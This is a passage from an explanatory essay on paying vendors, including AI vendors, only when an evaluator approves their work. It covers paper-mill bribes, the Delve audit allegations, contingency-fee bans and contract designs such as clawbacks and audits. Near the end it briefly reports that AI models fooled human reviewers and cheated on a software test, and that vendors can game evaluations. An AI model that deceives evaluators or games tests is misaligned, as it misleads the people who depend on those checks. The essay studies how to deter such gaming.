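Some mills pay editors too. *Welcome agent cooperate with us* (Wise, 2024) describes the online dealings of two mills, one Chinese and one Jordanian, which offered editors $500 to $800 per paper. Some editors and reviewers openly asked for bribes, and journals accepted papers as soon as the money arrived. At those prices, an editor who let through 20 papers a year would make at least $10,000. The payment is small compared with what a paper can be worth to its author, since some Chinese universities have paid bonuses of many thousands of dollars.

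An agent for one paper mill claimed that more than 50 editors had already signed up, according to passages from an investigation by *Science* and Retraction Watch quoted on Slashdot. The same passages say the agent posted screenshots of transfers, the largest of them $20,000 or more. The agent was trying to recruit more editors and had reason to exaggerate. The investigators identified more than 30 editors of reputable journals who appeared to be involved, Research Professional News reports. One publisher replied that its code of conduct already forbids editors to accept payments it hasn't authorised in writing.

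Nobody knows how many fake papers get published. Publishers estimate that about 2 percent of submissions are probably fake at most journals, and much more at some, according to Popular Science's *Fake papers are contaminating the world’s scientific literature*. RealClearInvestigations' *Paper Chase* (2025) cites research suggesting that the number of suspected paper-mill articles doubles every 18 months. At that rate it would grow tenfold in five years. Some of the growth could come from better detection, because the figure counts only articles that someone suspects. Nearly 200 published articles, in fields from nursing to the humanities, may have come through a single mill, according to Retraction Watch's *Revealed* (2021).

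It's also unclear how many of these papers needed a bribe. A mill can get a fake paper past an honest editor through ordinary persuasion if the editor doesn't notice anything wrong.

### A dispute over AI compliance software

Companies that handle other firms' data often need a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor gives an opinion on their security controls. The company being audited usually pays the auditor, as the factories did in Gujarat. Delve sells AI software that helps companies prepare for these audits.

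In March 2026 an anonymous writer, drawing on leaked data, alleged that Delve had produced fake evidence and written auditors' conclusions for them, and that the auditors simply approved the results (DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*). According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the allegations include conclusions written before the period under review had ended and controls marked effective despite missing evidence. Delve denies the claims, saying that it doesn't issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates.

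The allegations don't establish what happened, but a vendor in this position could have a lot of influence over an auditor. A company that needs one audit a year is a small customer, but a vendor that sends an auditor 500 such companies at $5,000 each controls $2.5 million of the auditor's annual income. The vendor could send those companies elsewhere if the auditor became too strict.

### The evaluator's pay and the applicant's

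In Gujarat, most of the false reporting came from how auditors got their work and pay. The reform did not change the legal penalties, and factories still had reason to want a clean report, yet false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. The repeat checks probably caused part of that drop. In Chile, drivers already wanted to pass before the new stations opened, but emissions rejections fell by half once existing stations had to compete for customers.

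The applicant's incentives still affected how much the public was harmed. Honest reports reduced pollution mainly at the factories that faced severe penalties. Applicants' rewards also pay for the bribes, and paper mills would have few customers if universities and hospitals didn't reward publications so heavily. But rewarding applicants doesn't necessarily lead to bad approvals. After three countries introduced the cash bonuses described earlier, submissions to *Science* rose, but publications didn't clearly increase. Honest editors had more papers to reject, but an editor who takes bribes could have used the extra submissions to sell more acceptances.

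Most AI services known to charge on approval deal with evaluators that the vendor can't choose. The US Patent and Trademark Office usually assigns examiners at random. The office gains from granting patents because it collects renewal fees only on those it has granted, but the examiner doesn't get a share. In a card dispute, the cardholder's bank decides, and its interest in keeping the customer gives it a reason to reject the merchant's evidence. A success fee would be riskier for security certificates, because the client can choose among competing auditors and a strict auditor may lose the work.

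## Rules and contract terms that make quality pay

Laws and professional codes forbid some people from working for a success fee. These rules were written for human professionals, so they apply only in part to AI vendors. Where success fees are legal, a client can add contract terms that make the vendor lose money for bad work. The research on contracts for AI output uses benchmark results, not records of real contracts.

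### Who may not work for a success fee

Investors rely on financial auditors to judge companies' accounts, so auditors are evaluators. Under the rules of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of public companies, an American accounting firm does not count as independent if it has a contingent fee arrangement with a company it audits, according to Cooley's *SEC approves PCAOB's new ethics and independence rules*. Illinois bars its registered accountants from taking contingent fees from clients whose accounts they audit or review. The Illinois General Assembly's *Contingent Fees* defines such a fee as one that depends in any way on the result, so calling it a refund wouldn't get around the rule.

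Most American states also treat a contingency fee for an expert witness as improper, although the lawyer who hires the expert may work for a share of the award. Everyone expects the lawyer to argue one side, and an opposing lawyer gets to reply. The court relies on the expert for facts it can't easily check, and an expert with a stake in the verdict would have a reason to slant them.

More than 40 states and the District of Columbia ban success fees for lobbying, according to *When Hiring a Lobbyist, Beware of Contingent Fee Restrictions* (2022). AALEP's *Regulating Lobbying Contingency or Success Fees* traces the reasoning to old Supreme Court opinions. The Court feared that a lobbyist who earns nothing from a loss might do anything to win, regardless of the fee's size. Ohio requires clients to pay lobbyists for their efforts whatever the government decides, but allows ordinary sales commissions,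 according to the Ohio Joint Legislative Ethics Committee's *Contingency Fees Prohibited*.

Grant writers' ethics codes often forbid success fees too. A common reason is that funders give money for a project and don't want part of it to go to whoever wrote the application.

### Tax refunds and the Ridgely ruling

Since 1994, US tax rules have barred accountants, lawyers and other tax practitioners from charging contingency fees to prepare original tax returns. In 2007 the IRS extended the ban to most refund claims, but still allowed contingency fees for work in court and for defending a return the IRS had begun to examine. The ban was meant to stop practitioners and clients from taking aggressive positions in the hope of avoiding an audit (Federal Register, 2024).

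Suppose a preparer takes 20 percent of a doubtful $10,000 refund. If the IRS examines one such claim in 100 and always spots the problem, the false approval rate is 99 percent and the preparer's fee averages $1,980. Once an examination has started, the false approval rate is much lower, and the fee depends more on having a good case. The 2007 rule roughly followed the earlier model because it allowed success fees where somebody was checking.

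Gerald Ridgely, an accountant who said the rule had cost him clients and revenue, challenged the part about refund claims filed before any examination. In July 2014 a federal court in Washington ruled in his favour. Tax Notes' *IRS Lacks Authority to Regulate Preparation, Filing of Refund Claims* (2014) reprints the opinion. The law lets the Treasury regulate "the practice of representatives" who appear before it. The court reasoned that an accountant who only prepares and files a claim can't legally bind the client and isn't yet arguing a case. The IRS replied that if an accountant sometimes practises before it, its rules cover everything he does, but the court thought this would let the IRS regulate work unrelated to tax disputes. The court didn't decide whether the fees were a good idea. The IRS chose not to appeal, according to Berry.

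Employers later claimed much of the Employee Retention Credit on amended returns, the kind of claim the ruling had exempted from the ban. The ruling probably explains only part of the boom in these claims, because many promoters were marketing companies that the ban might not have covered anyway.

In December 2024 the Treasury proposed a way around the ruling. The proposal would classify charging contingency fees for preparing returns and refund claims as "disreputable conduct", for which the Treasury can suspend a practitioner whether or not the work counts as practice. Bloomberg Government's *IRS and Congress Clash Over How to Regulate Tax Prep Industry* reports that the Trump administration then paused new rules, which left the proposal's future unclear. In February 2026 the IRS was still directing practitioners to the 2014 version of its rules. Many accountants can't charge these fees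 anyway, because their main professional body and many state boards forbid it.

### Why patent attorneys avoid success fees

Patent attorneys have mostly commercial reasons for refusing to work on contingency. IPWatchdog's *Why Patent Attorneys Don’t Work on Contingency* calls an attorney who will obtain a patent on those terms "the industry equivalent of a unicorn". Even a very simple application takes about 20 hours to draft properly, the attorney can't control the examiner, and any money from the invention may be years away. Inventors who have paid nothing also tend to give up at the first setback. The patent attorney who wrote the article had tried such deals and never made money from them.

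These objections mostly concern taking a share of what an invention earns, which is much riskier than charging a fee due when the examiner allows a claim. AI also weakens the objection about time. At $400 an hour, 20 hours of unpaid drafting costs an attorney $8,000. If AI cut the job to two and a half hours, as Paximal's estimate implies, the attorney would lose $1,000 worth of time on a refusal. So success fees for patents may have been rare because drafting was expensive.

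A reader who commented on the article raised a different objection, that payment on grant encourages narrow claims.

### Vendors without a licence

Many of these rules apply only to people with a particular licence or role. The IRS's *Drawing the Line* (2026) lists five kinds of tax practitioner: attorneys, certified public accountants, enrolled agents, enrolled retirement plan agents and enrolled actuaries. A software company is none of these, and preparing returns for pay isn't "practice". An AI vendor that prepared refund claims for a 20 percent share would fall outside the current rules, and apparently outside the 2024 proposal too. If the Treasury adopted the proposal, licensed accountants could no longer offer those terms, and some of their business might go to firms that the IRS can't suspend.

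Congress avoided this problem when it penalised Employee Retention Credit promoters in 2025, because it defined a promoter by the work and the income from it. A rule's wording can also affect whether it covers companies. North Carolina General Assembly's *Contingency fees prohibited* bars any "individual" from lobbying for a success fee, so it may not cover a company that sells AI lobbying. Iowa Legislature's *Lobbyist compensation defined; contingency fee lobbying prohibited* (2025) bars any "person" from offering or accepting such a fee for lobbying the executive branch, and in law "person" usually includes companies. Neither state's rule would cover an ordinary application for a federal patent.

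The bans on auditors' success fees wouldn't apply to the vendor of compliance software either. Although the audit firm has to charge the same whatever it finds, the vendor that prepares the company for the audit could still agree to be paid only if the company passes.

A licensing rule can still affect an AI service indirectly when a licensed person has to sign the work. In June 2026 the IRS told tax practitioners that they remain fully responsible for anything they produce with AI, according to WICPA's *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners* (2026). Patent practitioners have a similar duty when they sign an application. But making practitioners responsible for accuracy doesn't ban success fees. A vendor could pay its practitioner a flat salary while charging clients only on approval, and the pressure to win approval would then come from the vendor.

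In *Software's Fourth Pricing Revolution Emerging for AI Agents*, Jia expects AI vendors to face safeguards like those for lawyers, whose contingency agreements must be in writing and explain how the fee works. Such safeguards would protect clients from surprises but wouldn't protect a competitor from a bad patent, because a clearly written contract can still reward persuasion.

### Telling the evaluator how the vendor is paid

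The tax section of the New York State Bar Association wants taxpayers to disclose contingency fees on their returns and refund claims, so the IRS can look at those claims more closely. Cadwalader's *Comments Would Limit Circular 230 Proposed Regulations* (2025) reports that the section prefers this to a ban, which could hurt people who can't afford to pay in advance. The section also argues that existing rules forbid unreasonable tax positions.

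Disclosing success fees could help an evaluator who has little time. Suppose the IRS receives 1,000 claims, 200 of them prepared by vendors on success fees. Of those 200, 40 percent are bad, compared with 10 percent of the other 800. If the IRS can examine only 100 claims, it would find about 16 bad ones by choosing at random and about 40 by choosing only from claims with success fees.

The advantage disappears if nearly every vendor charges a success fee. It also shrinks if vendors can rename the fee, so the rule has to cover refunds and discounts that depend on approval. An evaluator who treats a success fee as evidence against the applicant will reject more good work from people who chose that fee because they had no money. Patent examiners would also need more time, because knowing that an attorney has a reason to persuade them doesn't help them find an earlier patent.

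### Clawbacks

A clawback makes the vendor repay the fee if someone later finds that approved work is bad. In the earlier example, the vendor had a $2,000 success fee and could spend $100 per piece on quality, $100 on persuasion, or both. Let *X* be the expected repayment for each bad piece approved, which is the clawback amount multiplied by the chance that somebody finds the fault.

| Expected repayment, *X* | What the vendor buys | Good share of approved work | Share of bad work that must be found if the clawback is $2,000 |
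| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below $400 | Persuasion | 64% | Below 20% |
| $400 to $750 | Both | 73% | 20% to 37.5% |
| Above $750 | Quality | 82% | Above 37.5% |

The first threshold is the clawback at which a vendor that already pays for persuasion would break even by also improving quality. Improving quality would bring in $80 more in fees per piece but cost $100, so the vendor would lose $20 without a clawback. It would also reduce the number of bad pieces approved from 25 to 20 per 100. If the clawback is *X* for each bad piece approved, that reduction saves the vendor 0.05*X* per piece, which offsets the $20 loss at *X* = $400.

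The second threshold is *X* = $750, where a vendor that already pays for quality gains nothing from persuasion. Persuasion would bring in $160 more in fees per piece and cost $100, a gain of $60. It would also add eight bad approvals per 100 pieces, which would cost the vendor 0.08*X* per piece, or $60 at the threshold.

So the client doesn't need to catch most bad work, but it still has to catch more than a third, which is a lot. A larger penalty would make this easier. If the vendor had to repay $4,000 for each bad piece, the thresholds would fall to 10 and 18.75 percent.

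A clawback is less effective at stopping the vendor from submitting work it knows to be bad. The evaluator in the example approves 30 percent of such work, so if an attempt costs $100, submitting it is profitable until *X*, the expected clawback per bad approval, reaches about $1,667. With a $2,000 clawback, somebody would have to find 83 percent of the bad approvals. Limiting attempts or charging for failed ones deters such submissions more directly.

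For a clawback to work, someone also has to want the fault found. An inventor who proves that their own patent is invalid might recover $2,000 but lose the patent. A merchant who wrongly wins a card dispute has even less reason to complain. In such cases the client benefits from the false approval, so a clawback that only the client can claim will rarely cost the vendor anything. The right to claim would have to go to someone who gains from finding bad work, such as the evaluator, an insurer or a competitor. School districts, by contrast, want pupils to learn, so a district that discovers a score came from coaching has a reason to ask for its money back.

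### Vendors that fail before the fault appears

A clawback is worth nothing if the vendor has gone out of business. If 15 percent of AI vendors failed each year and faults took six years to surface, only about 38 percent of vendors would still exist by then. For a $2,000 clawback to reach the $400 threshold, somebody would have to find 53 percent of bad approvals, compared with 20 percent if every vendor survived. Reaching the $750 threshold would require finding over 99 percent.

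Bad work can itself cause the vendor to fail, because the same software fault may affect many files. If 1,000 clients discovered the same fault, the vendor would owe $2 million at once. A vendor with few assets might take that risk, since it can't lose more than it has and its owners may already have taken out the profits.

The client can deal with this by having a neutral third party hold the fee in escrow, or by requiring the vendor to buy insurance or a bond. Under escrow, a young company that pays 8 percent interest would value $2,000 in six years at about $1,260 today, so it would charge more or refuse the contract. Insurance costs less up front, and the insurer would have a reason to check the vendor's work. But if the insurer charges every vendor the same premium, a vendor saves nothing by improving.

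Delay also makes it harder to tell who is at fault. A patent may fail because the drafter overlooked an old document, because the law changed, or because a challenger spent heavily on a search. If the vendor has to repay in all three cases, it will charge for risks it can't control.

### Random audits

In an audit, someone independent of the vendor later rechecks a sample of approved work more carefully. This removes the need to wait for a fault to surface, and it works well with penalties larger than the fee.

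Suppose an auditor checks 10 percent of approved work, catches 80 percent of the bad pieces it checks, and charges $1,500 per check. The auditor would then catch 8 percent of all bad approvals. If the vendor had to refund its $2,000 fee for each one caught, *X* would be only $160, and the vendor would still spend money only on persuasion. For *X* to reach the $750 threshold, the penalty would have to be $9,375. If the contract allowed only a refund, the auditor would have to check 47 percent of approved work, raising the average cost of auditing from $150 to about $700 per approved piece.

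Large penalties make the auditor's mistakes expensive. If the auditor wrongly fails 5 percent of good work, those mistakes cost the vendor an average of about $47 per good approval. Two or three of them could ruin a small vendor, even one that did careful work. Allowing appeals would help, but it would add to the cost.

A client with one patent can't take a sample, so somebody has to organise audits across many clients. A patent office could publish the results of its own quality reviews for each firm, but the samples might be too small to compare vendors. A 1 percent review of a firm with 1,000 patents would cover only ten. The vendor must not choose the sample or the auditor, a rule that was also central to the Gujarat reform.

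Because a software fault may recur across files, a single failed audit can also help an AI vendor find and correct the others.

### A fixed fee with a small bonus

In the earlier example, paying $660 up front and $900 on approval stopped the vendor from buying persuasion but gave it no reason to improve its work. A small bonus deters persuasion even if clients never discover bad work, so it suits markets where faults are rarely found.

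Under the bonus contract, a clawback makes improving quality profitable only if it takes back nearly everything the client paid. The improvement costs the vendor $100 and raises its expected bonus by only $54. It also reduces bad approvals by three per 100 pieces, so the clawback, *X*, would have to exceed $1,533 to make up the other $46. With a $2,000 success fee, the same improvement raises expected fees by $120, which covers its cost without a clawback. The clawback then only has to remove the profit from persuasion.

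The better contract therefore depends on how often someone can find bad work later. If this rarely happens, a small bonus does less harm. If audits or complaints reveal more than about 40 percent of bad approvals, the large fee with a clawback gets better work.

### Payment for work that lasts

A client can hold back part of the fee until the approved work has held up for some time. This has much the same effect as a clawback, except that the client already has the money and doesn't have to recover it from a bankrupt vendor, but the vendor takes on the risk that the client won't pay.

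A bad patent can survive simply because nobody challenges it. If the client holds back $1,000 for five years and challengers overturn 2 percent of bad patents in that time, a bad patent costs the vendor $20 on average. Competitors are also more likely to challenge a valuable patent than a narrow one they can design around, so the payment would favour narrow patents like the one for the plant pot with a hinge that locks at 40 to 45 degrees. A clawback for invalid patents has the same weakness.

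A contract could instead pay the vendor, say, $500 each time the patent is renewed. US patent owners have to pay the first renewal fee three and a half years after the grant, and they are unlikely to pay it for a patent they consider worthless, so the vendor would have some reason to care about the patent's value. The inventor alone decides whether to renew, so there is no outside evaluator to persuade. But the inventor might let a marginal patent lapse to avoid the extra $500, and many patents lapse because the product failed, which isn't the vendor's fault.

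A school district could base part of a tutoring vendor's fee on pupils' scores on a test the following year, preferably one the vendor hasn't seen. Pupils may have forgotten last-minute exam tricks by then. They will also have had another year of ordinary teaching, so the district would need to compare their scores with those of similar pupils who didn't get the tutoring.

### Specifying what the work must achieve

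A client can prevent the vendor from asking for too little by stating in advance what the approved work must include, such as the list of competing products described earlier.

Such terms are hard to write. Jia cites a survey by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in which 47 percent of corporate buyers struggled to define measurable outcomes for AI. Another 25 percent found it hard to agree on how much of the value came from the AI, and 24 percent said outcomes often depended on things outside the vendor's control. A court may refuse to enforce terms that are too vague.

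Paying for approval avoids much of this difficulty because nobody can dispute whether the examiner allowed a claim. That is a large part of its appeal, but it tempts clients to make approval the only condition for payment. If the contract also requires a certain scope, the parties can again disagree about whether a claim meets the requirement, so the contract has to name someone to decide. The requirement also can't cover every possibility, and the vendor will still have earned its full fee if a competitor later invents a design that neither the client nor the vendor thought of.

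### Paying for a second opinion

A client could pay the vendor only if the examiner approves the work and an independent attorney agrees that it's good. Suppose the attorney approves 90 percent of good work and 10 percent of bad work, and the vendor's tricks fool only the examiner. The table assumes the $2,000 fee from the base example.

| What the vendor buys | Chance that both approve | Gain after costs |
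| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 42% | $0 |
| Quality | 49.8% | $56 |
| Persuasion | 43% | −$80 |
| Both | 50.6% | −$28 |

The vendor spends only on quality, because most of the extra bad work that persuasion gets past the examiner doesn't get past the attorney. The client needs the attorney's second opinion only on applications the examiner approves, so at $500 per opinion, the cost averages about $330 per application.

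This depends on the two reviewers making different mistakes. If the same trick also raised the attorney's false approval rate from 10 to 40 percent, the vendor would buy both. A second AI model from the same family as the vendor's could be a poor choice of reviewer because it may accept the same errors. The attorney also has to judge things the examiner doesn't, such as commercial value. Otherwise, a valid but worthless patent will pass both reviews.

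### Contracts designed for AI output

Computer scientists have begun to work out how clients should pay for AI output when they can't see how the vendor produced it. They focus on a vendor that charges for its best model and secretly uses a cheaper one. That problem differs from persuading an outside evaluator, but much of the mathematics applies to both.

Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, propose paying according to an automatic quality score. In the simplest case, the output either passes or fails. The payment for a pass must then be at least

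(extra cost of the better model) / (difference in pass rates)

If the better model costs the vendor $1 more per task and passes 60 percent of the time instead of 50, the client has to pay at least $10 per pass to make it worthwhile for the vendor to use. If it passes 80 percent of the time, $3.33 is enough. The difference in pass rates plays the same role here as *g* − *b* in the earlier model. When good work passes only slightly more often than bad work, the client has to offer a very large success fee to get quality, and large fees also make persuading the evaluator more profitable.

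Saig and colleagues calculated these payments for three sizes of Meta's CodeLlama model on two sets of programming problems, one with 974 basic problems and one with 164 harder ones. The client had to pay more for the easier set because the largest model had less of an advantage over the smaller ones there. So a client can't set the fee based on difficulty alone.

The client also doesn't know what each model costs the vendor to run. Saig and colleagues therefore designed contracts that work for any costs up to a known limit. For the programming problems, this protection raised payments by about 15 percent. They prove that the best such contract pays a fixed amount when the output passes the statistical test that best distinguishes the top model from the others.

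Another exercise used GPT-4's ratings of Llama 2 models' answers to 80 conversation prompts, on a scale from 1 to 10. The cheapest contract on average, at $4.82 per million tokens, paid only for the highest-quality answers, up to $12.20. A contract designed to keep the maximum payment low paid nothing for the worst answers, a basic rate for middling ones and extra for the best. Its maximum was $6.63, but it cost $5.48 on average. A vendor that dislikes risk might prefer the second contract, which resembles a fixed fee with a bonus. These dollar figures are rough estimates based on the cost of electricity.

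*Clause for Concern*, a purely theoretical 2025 paper by Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, adds the option of paying for a closer inspection. For example, a client might compile a program for free, then decide whether to pay a programmer to read it. In one of the paper's examples, scaled up here, good work is worth $2,000 to the client and costs the vendor $1,000, but the client can tell it from worthless work only by paying $1,000 for an inspection. Paying both the vendor and the inspector leaves the client with nothing, although the work would have been worth doing if the two sides could trust each other.

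The client can reduce the average cost of inspection by checking jobs at random and paying more when the inspected work is good. If the client inspects one job in ten and pays $10,000 for good work, the average inspection cost falls to $100. With one inspection in 100 and a $100,000 payment, it falls to $10. Garbuz and colleagues show that the client can keep lowering the cost this way indefinitely, so there is no best contract. In practice, the client would run out of money or the vendor would refuse to work for such a small chance of being paid.

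They restore a sensible answer by requiring that an inspection never raise the vendor's pay. This is similar to a refund clawback, because payments in their model can't go below zero, so the vendor can lose only its fee. Another solution is to stop the client from committing to an inspection rate in advance. The client must then be willing to carry out the inspections it announces, and that requirement is realistic for a client who would rather save the money once the work is done.

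*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, from March 2026, comes from the same five researchers and repeats many of these results, so it isn't independent support for them. It adds two experiments with benchmark data. In one, described earlier, the client inspects only short answers. The other uses 500 real software bugs and six OpenAI models, and the client runs a few tests on the vendor's fixes, then decides whether to run more.

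In that experiment, when further tests were cheap, the best contract used them after the vendor passed every initial test, much like an audit of approved work. When they cost more, the best contract used them only after the vendor failed every initial test, to give it a second chance to earn its fee. When they were too expensive, the client did best without them. The best combination was three initial tests and 17 more if needed. The researchers estimated these results from each model's average success rate, assuming that test results were independent. They did not test how real vendors would respond to the contracts.

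They also warn that a vendor can game a simple evaluation, such as one based on answer length. They consider software tests and direct human evaluation much harder to game.

There are reasons to doubt this. Models fooled human reviewers in Wen and colleagues' experiments and cheated on a software test in Vaid's. A large set of hidden tests would be harder to cheat on than two visible ones, but a vendor that receives thousands of results may gradually work out what the tests contain, so the client would have to keep replacing them.

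A client can use these contracts only if it can set the terms. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen expect that if a few AI providers dominate the market, only large customers will be able to negotiate payment by results. An inventor who wants one patent will usually have to accept the vendor's standard contract, but could still ask the vendor to list the products that the claims must cover. If the vendor refuses, the inventor can pay an independent attorney to read the claims before agreeing to narrow them.
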